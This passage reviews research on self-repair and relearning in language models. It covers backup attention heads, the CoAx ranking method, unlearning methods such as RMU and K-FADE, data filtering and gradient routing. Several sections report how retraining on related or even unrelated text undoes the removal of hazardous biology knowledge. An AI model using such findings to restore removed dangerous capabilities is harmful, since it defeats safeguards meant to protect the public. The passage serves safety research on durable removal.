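The heads' direct effects support the same conclusion. Removing the primary name movers took away 2.52 logits of direct support. The backups' contribution then rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and the other 133 heads' contribution rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. The eight known backups therefore account for only about half of the repair. Part of the other heads' gain probably comes from reduced copy suppression.

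The main test was whether CoAx would rank those eight backup heads above the other 133 heads. The developers report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based importance score in the intact model | 0.665 |
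| Effect of ablating each head after the primary set is gone | 0.758 |
| Same gradient-based score, change after the primary set is gone | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| Co-activation with the primary name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the damage. Looking only at the damaged model also picks up heads that were already important before it. Even the gradient score does well when it measures the change between the two.

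The last row matters most for prediction because it involves no ablation. Co-activation is the correlation, across prompts, between how strongly a head responds and how strongly the primary name movers respond. Attention to the correct name in the intact model does even better, with an AUC of 0.96, but a researcher has to know what name movers do before trying it. Scores that treat each head separately did not reveal these backups, but a measure of how heads relate to each other or to the task could find them in advance.

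The weights may also help predict recovery. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their comparison of writing and reading weights on the ten IOI heads downstream of two of the name movers. For the reading weights that determine where a head attends, a closer match went with a stronger response to a change in the name movers' signal (rank correlation 0.82). The other reading weights showed no such relation. This fits the mechanism, since the name movers affect backups mainly by changing where they attend, but ten heads are a small sample.

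CoAx had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads and six of its top twenty were known backups. Some of the others may be real backups that nobody had labelled. To test this, the developers ablated the primary set and held CoAx's top eight at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were held fixed and 0.27 when eight random heads were.

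The ranking depends on removing the right primary set. The developers searched 5,000 random triples of heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing the sixteen closest matches instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, worse than guessing. Adding four unrelated heads to the true primary set lowered the AUC to 0.74, while using only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94. It therefore seems safer to specify too few components than too many.

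The test is slightly circular, since Wang and colleagues had found the backups by ablating the name movers. The developers therefore built a second list from attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct effects in the intact model. CoAx reached an AUC of 0.983 on the five dormant heads on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablations. Three of the five were already on the original list, so the two tests are not fully independent.

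### Other mechanisms and other models

The method predicts repair much less well outside the name movers. The developers removed four types of head in GPT-2 small, using three prompt formats for each. They measured the repair due to every remaining head by holding it at its normal output, then compared this with CoAx scores from separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. It was about 0.20 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for heads that reduce attention to the repeated name, and 0.03 for heads that detect duplicate tokens. CoAx scores thus contain some information about which heads will compensate, but far too little to predict how much each one will.

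A second experiment covered eight other models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The developers removed each model's four strongest induction heads, along with ten more heads chosen by CoAx or another method, and measured the total damage to the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. The figures show this damage relative to the damage from removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

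| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | Best gradient-based score | Next-strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.6 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5 | 3.2 | 22.4 | 3.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

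CoAx and the simpler methods all beat random choice in every model. Averaged over model families, the best gradient-based score did slightly better than CoAx (6.9 against 6.7) and didn't need a scan of the damaged model. Any choice of heads that does a lot of damage also scores well in this comparison, whether or not the heads are backups. The comparison is weaker evidence than the IOI test, where the developers could check the ranking against known backups.

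### Two patterns called redundancy

Backups make a joint removal do more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Researchers often find the opposite, and many call both patterns redundancy. The three logic gates that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use to describe circuits make the difference clear. Suppose two components feed a third:

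| Gate | What the third component does | Loss from removing either one | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | Adds the two inputs | 1 | 2 |
| OR | Works if either input is present | 0 | 1 |
| AND | Works only if both are present | 1 | 1 |

In the OR gate, each input can substitute for the other, so removing both causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. In the AND gate, neither input can substitute for the other, so removing one already causes the full loss, and the joint loss is smaller than the sum.

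In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort numbers. Ablating certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. Substitution is the more likely explanation for these results. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times the loss that the individual results predict, but this overstates the interaction because the ratio compares the joint loss with the average single loss, not with the sum of the single losses. In one of the ten networks, single ablations lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points and the joint ablation lowered it by only 14, less than twice the average single loss.

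Removing parts together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of removing each alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. The study ablated learned features related to the same biological process and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The median ratio was 0.74 for pairs, and the average ratio was 0.59 for groups of three. In the three-way tests, 94.1% of the 5,000 effects measured on later features were smaller than the sum, and seven were larger.

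These results are evidence against backups, at least among the features tested, because features that could replace each other would give ratios above 1. Kendiukhov also concludes that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once, but an AND gate is such a gate, and it produces ratios below 1. The effects clearly overlap, and removal data alone cannot show why they do.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), reports ratios of 0.17 to 0.24 for groups of six attention heads. It attributes these low ratios to the six heads compensating for each other, but they cannot do that when all six are removed. Overlap, or repair by other heads, is a better explanation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a similar result in four language models and describes it as overlap. The effect of removing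 the five strongest induction heads, plus the effect of removing the rest of their wider group, was well over the effect of removing the whole group together.

The choice of measure can also create an apparent interaction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images when the picture conflicts with what the model already knows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one head alone did not. Ablating individual heads still shifted the logits by 0.2 to 1.7. Because an answer changes only when the total shift passes a threshold, heads whose effects add up could produce this result without substituting for one another. Comparing joint and separate effects in logits avoids this problem.

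### Components that become active only after a removal

There is more evidence for backup heads than for features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. The closest result for such features comes from Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false experiments. Many of the neurons they examined pushed the intact model away from the correct verdict, but pushed it toward that verdict once the researchers changed the main neurons' signal enough.

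However, according to the fitted lines, the four neurons described in most detail, one from each model, all still opposed the correct verdict at zero signal, though less strongly. They began to support it only after the signal had reversed. Deleting the main neurons would therefore weaken this opposition without turning these four into replacements.

Even for backup heads, evidence of dormancy can depend on the experiment. The CoAx paper presents head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small as a clear example of a dormant head, since its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits after all three name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response in the same head, but they altered only two of the name movers and measured the head's total effect. Either difference might explain the disagreement. If the remaining name mover explains it, a component may look irrelevant until every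 part it backs up is removed.

### More than one circuit for the same task

Researchers often look for the circuit behind an ability, meaning a small set of components and connections that can perform the task without the rest of the model. Such a circuit is a poor guide to what a developer should delete, because deleting it can leave a second route to the same behaviour intact. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs every connection into each AND gate but only one into each OR gate. Destroying the behaviour requires cutting every connection into each OR gate but only one into each AND gate.

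Most search methods start from a normal run and replace parts of it with values from an altered input. They find AND gates but miss some or all of the inputs to OR gates. Starting from the altered input and restoring parts of the normal run finds OR gates but misses some or all of the inputs to AND gates, so Chen and colleagues combine the two. The two approaches can rank the same parts very differently. On IOI sentences in GPT-2 medium, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the two sets of importance scores.

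Repeated searches can also return different circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of tokens. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different connections but were largely interchangeable. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's performance.

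Makou and colleagues suggest that redundant routes are one reason repeated searches select different connections, because a search that removes connections one by one has to keep some route, and small differences decide which. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This helps to explain a behaviour, but it may be the wrong rule for deletion, because a route that appears in only a few runs could be enough to preserve the ability.

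CoAx offers a partial check, in which a developer repeatedly adds the backups it finds to the primary set and scans again, until no component's effect grows much. The result can only be used to predict self-repair in a frozen model. If the model is trained further, a component that scored zero could still relearn the ability.

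## Experiments that retrain a model after removal

Researchers have retrained models after two kinds of edit. In physical removal, they remove chosen neurons or experts, so any recovery has to come from the rest of the network. In unlearning, they change weights but delete nothing, so retraining may only need to reverse a small change.

### Deleting neurons and retraining the rest

In an early experiment of the first kind, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*) trained three small language models to find and classify names in news text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows the F1 score for all types of name combined, which ranges from 0 to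 1 and penalises both missed names and false alarms.

| Model and neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after the removal, then regained almost all of it within two epochs of retraining. But the retraining data included labelled place names, so the model could have learned the task again from those examples, like the image classifiers of Meyes and colleagues.

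DistilGPT2 finished above its original score, which recovery alone cannot explain. The original had trained on the task for only three epochs, so the additional training presumably helped. Lo and colleagues could have measured how much by giving an intact copy the same eight epochs, but they compared their results only with randomly pruned models. Deleting random neurons hurt DistilGPT2 far more than deleting the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking may have missed the neurons that this model most depended on.

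The neurons that responded most to place names shifted towards earlier layers. DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of them before pruning and 9% after retraining, while the share in layer 4 rose from 14% to 20%. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift from its last layer to the one before. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers. The figures come from ranking neurons by their response to place names, so they show where the strongest responders were but not how strongly they responded.

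Lo and colleagues also asked whether the neurons that took over had been "primed" by responding to something similar before pruning. They compared the words that activated each neuron most before pruning and after retraining. One neuron in DistilBERT initially responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". By the eighth epoch, they included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

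In DistilBERT, the neurons that responded strongly to place names after retraining tended to have had similar meanings beforehand. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept a similar meaning whether or not they responded to place names. The relation in these models is too weak for a developer to use priming to list the likely replacement neurons before deleting anything, and Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

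### Damaging experts and retraining the others

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, kept the damaged parts frozen during retraining, so the improvement had to come from the undamaged ones. They used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers, to imitate two forms of aphasia. First they damaged the experts one at a time to see which mattered for a test of grammar and which for a test of meaning. Then they made two damaged models, one for each test, by assigning random weights to roughly a hundred of the experts most important to that test. They retrained the remaining experts in each model on everyday dialogues.

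In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two sentences is correct, so guessing gives 50%. The meaning test measures the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

| State of the model | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.4% | 0.569 |
| Damaged | 57.4% | 0.089 |
| Retrained on 20–25% of the dialogues | 63.0% | 0.098 |
| Retrained on 50% | 63.4% | 0.115 |
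| Retrained on 75% | 64.5% | 0.120 |
| Retrained on all of them | 65.4% | 0.210 |
| Retrained on examples of the test task instead | 98.9% | 0.619 |

(Wang, Sun and colleagues give the smallest share as 20% in one place and 25% in another.)

After retraining on all the dialogues, the first model regained 44% of its lost grammar score and the second regained 25% of its lost meaning score. Most of the gain in grammar came with the smallest share of the data, while most of the gain in meaning came with the last quarter. The two models' results are not strictly comparable, because the second model trained for three epochs and the first for one.

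After training on the test task itself, both models scored higher than the intact model, and the grammar score exceeded the intact model's by more than 20 points. Much of that gain must be new learning. We cannot tell how much of either score reflects compensation for the damage without an intact model trained on the same examples.

The type of damage also complicates the result, because the overwritten experts kept producing random output whenever the router chose them. Part of the original loss may have come from this noise disrupting later parts of the network, and part of the recovery may be other experts learning to tolerate it. Deleting experts, as REX does, would avoid this problem.

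### Retraining on some removed facts and testing others

The main question after unlearning is whether it removed the knowledge at all. For the test described earlier, Deeb and Roger divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The facts included the years of historical events, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact regardless of how it is asked for.

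The test can distinguish suppression from removal because the edit acted on all five groups. If the edit only hid the facts, and hid them in the same way across groups, training on four groups can make the facts in the fifth accessible again.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The first, gradient difference, trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while training it normally on other text. The second trains it on wrong answers. The third, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that unwanted text pushes the activity in certain layers towards a fixed random vector, which gives later layers little usable information. It also keeps the activity on other text close to what it was before.

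The 88% figure comes from settings that reduced the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. Stronger settings did not prevent recovery either. The removed historical dates were still recoverable after RMU was applied at a strength that cut accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

Deeb and Roger checked whether such a test could miss knowledge that an edit had hidden fact by fact. They taught a model random birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while training only the second half, so the first half certainly still held the birthdays. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the unwanted birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test was therefore right both here, where the knowledge was present, and in the earlier check on an untaught model, where it was absent.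 Both cases are artificial, though.

The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning (a short period of further training) and then applied gradient difference or the wrong-answer method, the retrained model had less than 35% of the original's accuracy. This was close to the untaught model's accuracy, so these methods may really have removed most of the birthdays. After RMU, however, retraining recovered most of them.

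Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They had only one collection of this kind, but the contrast is a reason to distrust tests in which researchers add invented facts to a model and then remove them. An edit that looks durable in such a test may fail on knowledge from pretraining, the main training on large amounts of text.

### How close the retraining text is to what was removed

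Retraining can bring back removed knowledge even if the new text contains none of it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in evidence for the common assumption that the text's topic determines how much returns. The evidence came from BLUR, a benchmark that sorts retraining texts by topic. Each model in BLUR made one pass through its retraining text, so models with longer texts received more updates. Scores also rose and fell during retraining, so a single measurement could miss the peak.

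When Yoon and colleagues retrained on each text for the same number of updates and used the best score reached during retraining, texts on related topics lost most of their advantage. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored about as much of the trivia as passages about Harry Potter did.

Researchers proposed that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their subject. To test this, they took a model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors and made it unlearn the facts about ten of them. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where a named author was born. The other contained questions in the same form as the test questions, but about different authors.

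The first set contained the names that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The second set contained none of them but restored more. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, the first set restored nothing, while the second brought names back within a few updates. A model is unlikely to guess an unusual full name, so this is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights.

The names seem to have returned because unlearning suppressed the stock phrase before them more than the names themselves. Answers about names all began with nearly the same phrase, and retraining on the same kind of answer restored both the phrase and the name that followed. When Yoon and colleagues first rephrased the questions in many ways, unlearning suppressed names and stock phrases about equally. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining did not bring the names back.

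It is unclear how far this extends to knowledge from pretraining, which a model has usually been trained on in many forms. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity of form by counting the character changes needed to turn one sentence into another. On the three benchmarks of pretraining knowledge they examined, all the retraining texts scored between 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores vary too little to explain much of the difference in results.

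*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) adds a control model in a simpler setting, where models represent facts as links in a graph. Here too, the later training contains none of the forgotten facts.

### An edit that resists general text but not related documents

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, compared retraining texts on hazardous knowledge from pretraining. Their unlearning method, K-FADE, takes a few large steps instead of many small ones. Before each step, it estimates how strongly changes to the weights would alter the model's output on text that it should continue to handle normally. It then chooses

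change in weights ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹g

where g is the direction that most quickly makes the unwanted text less likely, G measures how sensitive the output on other text is to each change, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Dividing by G, in effect, makes the step small in directions that would disturb other text and larger in directions that would not.

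Eight such steps lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, on WMDP-Bio from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU lowered the score by about as much, but K-FADE disturbed the model's answers to unrelated instructions a little more than half as much as RMU did.

McKinney and colleagues then trained the edited models for 200 updates on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers or a small part of the removed text. In most cases, the models regained nearly all of the lost score. Training on Wikipedia articles alone returned the RMU model to its original score. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia articles best, but not the biology papers. McKinney and colleagues conclude that K-FADE does not effectively protect open-weight models.

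The resistance to retraining on general text may also apply mainly to text like Wikipedia articles. McKinney and colleagues used these articles to calculate G, so their method avoided changes that affect how the model handles them. Training on more of them would then do little to reverse the edit, but training on other general text might reverse more of it. However, RMU also used Wikipedia articles as the text to preserve and had no such resistance, so the way a method protects other text seems to matter.

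The importance of related documents here does not contradict Yoon and colleagues, because biology papers resemble the removed papers in both form and topic, and this experiment did not separate the effects of the two.

McKinney and colleagues also found that adding the stored weight change to a model after further training lowered its WMDP-Bio score again, even when that training used the removed text. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could do this with little compute, but the method does not help once other people hold the weights.

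### How much training the model receives

Recovery after unlearning often needs very little training. Yoon and colleagues used 4 to 30 updates, depending on the benchmark, in their tests on knowledge from pretraining. By contrast, the damaged OLMoE models were still improving when Wang, Sun and colleagues ran out of dialogues. This contrast is consistent with the difference between the two kinds of edit, but the studies also used different models, tests and data.

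The amount of training during removal also matters. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied a very mild edit, in which a developer continues to train a model on text that lacks the unwanted behaviour. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, deleted half of its rules and continued training on sequences that followed the other half. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output, but still interpreted them correctly in the input. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

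Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of the behaviour and the later loss of the underlying ability to different causes. For the network to stop using the deleted rules, its weights have to move steadily in one direction, and they travel a distance of about ηt in t updates of size η. The ability is lost later because of random differences between batches of training data. The resulting random steps partly cancel, so they move the weights only about η√t. Halving the update size should therefore double the time until the behaviour disappears and quadruple the time until the ability does. Measurements at three update sizes fitted this pattern.

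In a similar experiment with ordinary language, Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on English and French, then on English only. French disappeared from the model's output well before the hundredth update. If they reintroduced French soon after that, the model recovered it immediately. It relearned French much less readily once its internal representation of the language had begun to deteriorate, at around the hundredth update.

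Two edited models can both stop showing an ability yet differ greatly in how quickly they would regain it. The number of updates separating the two stages will not carry over to larger models. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation only in some cases when they tested open-weight coding models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Prolonging training to make an edit last would presumably also wear away other abilities that the training text does not exercise, because the drift is random.

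### How often the knowledge occurred in pretraining

Knowledge that appears often in a model's training data is harder to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models of 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with some people's biographies appearing ten times as often as others'. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the infrequent group, and tested whether the models could still complete the biographies.

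In the smallest model, unlearning people's employers reduced accuracy on the questions to below 20% for both groups, but accuracy at completing the biographies remained about 20 points higher for the frequent group. Testing only the questions would have missed this difference, which persisted in the larger models. Larger models also retained more of the biographies overall, even as they stopped answering the questions. Training the models to reply "I don't know" suppressed the answers, but accuracy at completing the biographies never fell below 98%.

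Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts, such as capital cities, in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the two names in each fact occurred close together in that text and compared facts whose counts differed at least a hundredfold. The effect of frequency is harder to isolate with real facts, because the capitals of well-known countries also appear in more varied contexts.

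They did not retrain the models afterwards. Their results imply that removal leaves more of a frequent fact for retraining to recover, but someone would need to test this directly. The difference Deeb and Roger found between pretraining knowledge and recently taught birthdays is consistent with this, though the two kinds of fact also differ in when and how the model learned them.

### Which directions the edit changed

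*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation of why retraining reverses some edits so easily. The researchers recorded the activity inside Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the text to be unlearned. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in this activity, and many minor directions accounted for the rest. Unlearning changed the activity mainly along the dominant directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

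Dominant directions carry features that many texts share, so almost every retraining example pushes on them. Minor directions carry details of particular texts, and the pushes from different examples tend to cancel. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a direction is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activity along that direction, T is the number of retraining updates and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, cσ²T is 0.03 and retraining reverses only 3%.

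The researchers propose leaving the dominant directions out of the quantity that unlearning tries to change. They combined this with two existing methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking trains the MLPs to produce outputs unlike their original ones. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that takes the dominant directions out of the weight updates instead. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions before and after retraining on other removed facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test. The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP-Bio and 68.4% on historical dates.

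| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio, before → after retraining | Dates, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU, minor directions | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9% → 47.6% | 30.7% → 37.4% |
| RMU with CIR, minor directions | 32.2% → 39.5% | 31.7% → 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking, minor directions | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
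| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor directions | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With the best combination, the WMDP-Bio score stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test, and the model's general knowledge fell by less than a point. But targeting minor directions alone lowered the WMDP-Bio score after retraining by only about one point with either basic method. Much of the improvement came from CIR, especially with MLP Breaking. CIR also works by avoiding dominant directions, so this still supports the explanation, but it suggests that where in the training process a method avoids them matters a lot.

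A further comparison gives better evidence that the choice of directions matters. With MLP Breaking and CIR, the researchers left out either the dominant directions or the same number of middle-ranking or random ones. After retraining, the three versions scored 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 29.7% when they left nothing out. Only leaving out the dominant directions helped much, and the gain was modest. It also depended on counting the average activity among the dominant directions. When the researchers stopped doing so, the score after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than leaving nothing out.

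The mathematical model also assumes that the retraining text varies along the same dominant directions as the removed text, so it applies most clearly to retraining on related material. Within that limit, it suggests that a developer could measure how much of an edit's effect lies along dominant directions before releasing a model. The experiments show that redirecting an edit can slow recovery, but they do not test whether this measurement would correctly rank a varied set of finished edits by how much each will recover.

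## Experiments that intervene while the model is being trained

Researchers who intervene during training can choose which weights will hold an ability before the model learns it, so they know where it is stored. They can also train a second model without the relevant text, to measure how quickly a model that never had the ability would learn it from the same retraining. Editing a finished model provides neither piece of information. Researchers can also damage the model at different stages of training to see whether timing affects recovery.

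### Leaving the text out

In data filtering, developers remove text about a subject before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about hazardous biology when training models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of keywords such as "pathogen", about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, they used a milder filter, in which a classifier checked the documents flagged by keywords and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

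O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted this better than models edited with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on unwanted text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, much as it undid RMU in McKinney and colleagues' experiments, but did not raise the filtered models' scores. We would expect this if the edited models still held the knowledge and the filtered models had never acquired it.

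A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. It did well on questions about a biology paper when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with prompts that supplied such information.

Filters can also work on single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One version of the filter replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were dropped instead, that fraction was about 1/30.

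They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. The model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, but the model with medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold. The results may differ because O'Brien's team used a filter that deliberately removed too much, or because they measured test scores instead of prediction error. Either way, a filtered model is a good control only if the filter caught most of the relevant text.

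### Giving an ability its own weights

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to cope with text that a filter misses. In each training step, the model predicts a piece of text, and the training software then computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to predict the text better. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the subject of the text, so that knowledge of one subject builds up in a chosen part of the network.

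Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer dedicates a few attention heads and MLP units in every block to the unwanted subject. If the subject is biology, training then follows these rules:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network runs | Dedicated weights only |
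| Labelled as other subjects | Dedicated weights set to zero | All the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | All weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the dedicated weights to zero. The rule for other subjects prepares the rest of the network for this by training it to work without those weights.

The original version of gradient routing blocked the error signal at the units' activity instead of at their weights. This distorted the signal reaching other parts of the network and still let unwanted text change some of the shared weights. In the test described next, a model trained this way learned so slowly that it ended training about as good as a filtered model was after 20% of training.

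Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They used SGTM to dedicate one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each block to biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

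| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million | 50 |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 325 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 350 |
| SGTM | 92 million | 350 |

The filtered models are the controls here. SGTM had no advantage over them in relearning biology, but RMU needed about 85% less biology text than the weakly filtered model.

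However, part of SGTM's resistance came from its slightly poorer general ability. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with versions of the filtered models from earlier in training, when they predicted general text about as well as SGTM. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model but improved faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge was still easy to recover.

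The dedicated weights may also have held relatively little biology. Even before the deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute, so the test is weaker evidence about removing a well-developed ability. A looser version with more dedicated units and fewer blocked changes raised the 15% to 70%, but after deletion it still matched an unfiltered model trained with 12% of the compute, compared with about 5% for filtering.

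Having too few dedicated weights may be one reason for the poor learning. *LACUNA* (2026) confined invented personal details to chosen weights in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Neither model memorised the details reliably when it could use only 1% or 2% of its weights, but both did with 5%. SGTM dedicated 1.6% of its MLP units and 3% of its attention heads to biology, though biology may need a different number of weights from personal details.

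### What happens to text that nobody labelled

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network from unlabelled text. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same ability ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training

One training run included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After part of the model was deleted, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by definition.

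Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Every model had the same number of dedicated heads and MLP units, so the larger models leaked less even though a smaller share of their weights was dedicated. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

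Leakage is low because the separation reinforces itself. Once training on labelled Spanish text has made the dedicated weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changes mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by comparing gradient size relative to weight size in the two parts of the network. Cloud and colleagues had predicted the effect and called it absorption.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. For each of several subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, GRAM adds a small removable module to every MLP layer. With complete labels, models with the modules removed closely matched filtered models at every size from 50 million parameters upwards. Training a GRAM model took no more compute than training an ordinary one, whereas filtering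 requires a separate model for every combination of subjects the developer wants to offer.

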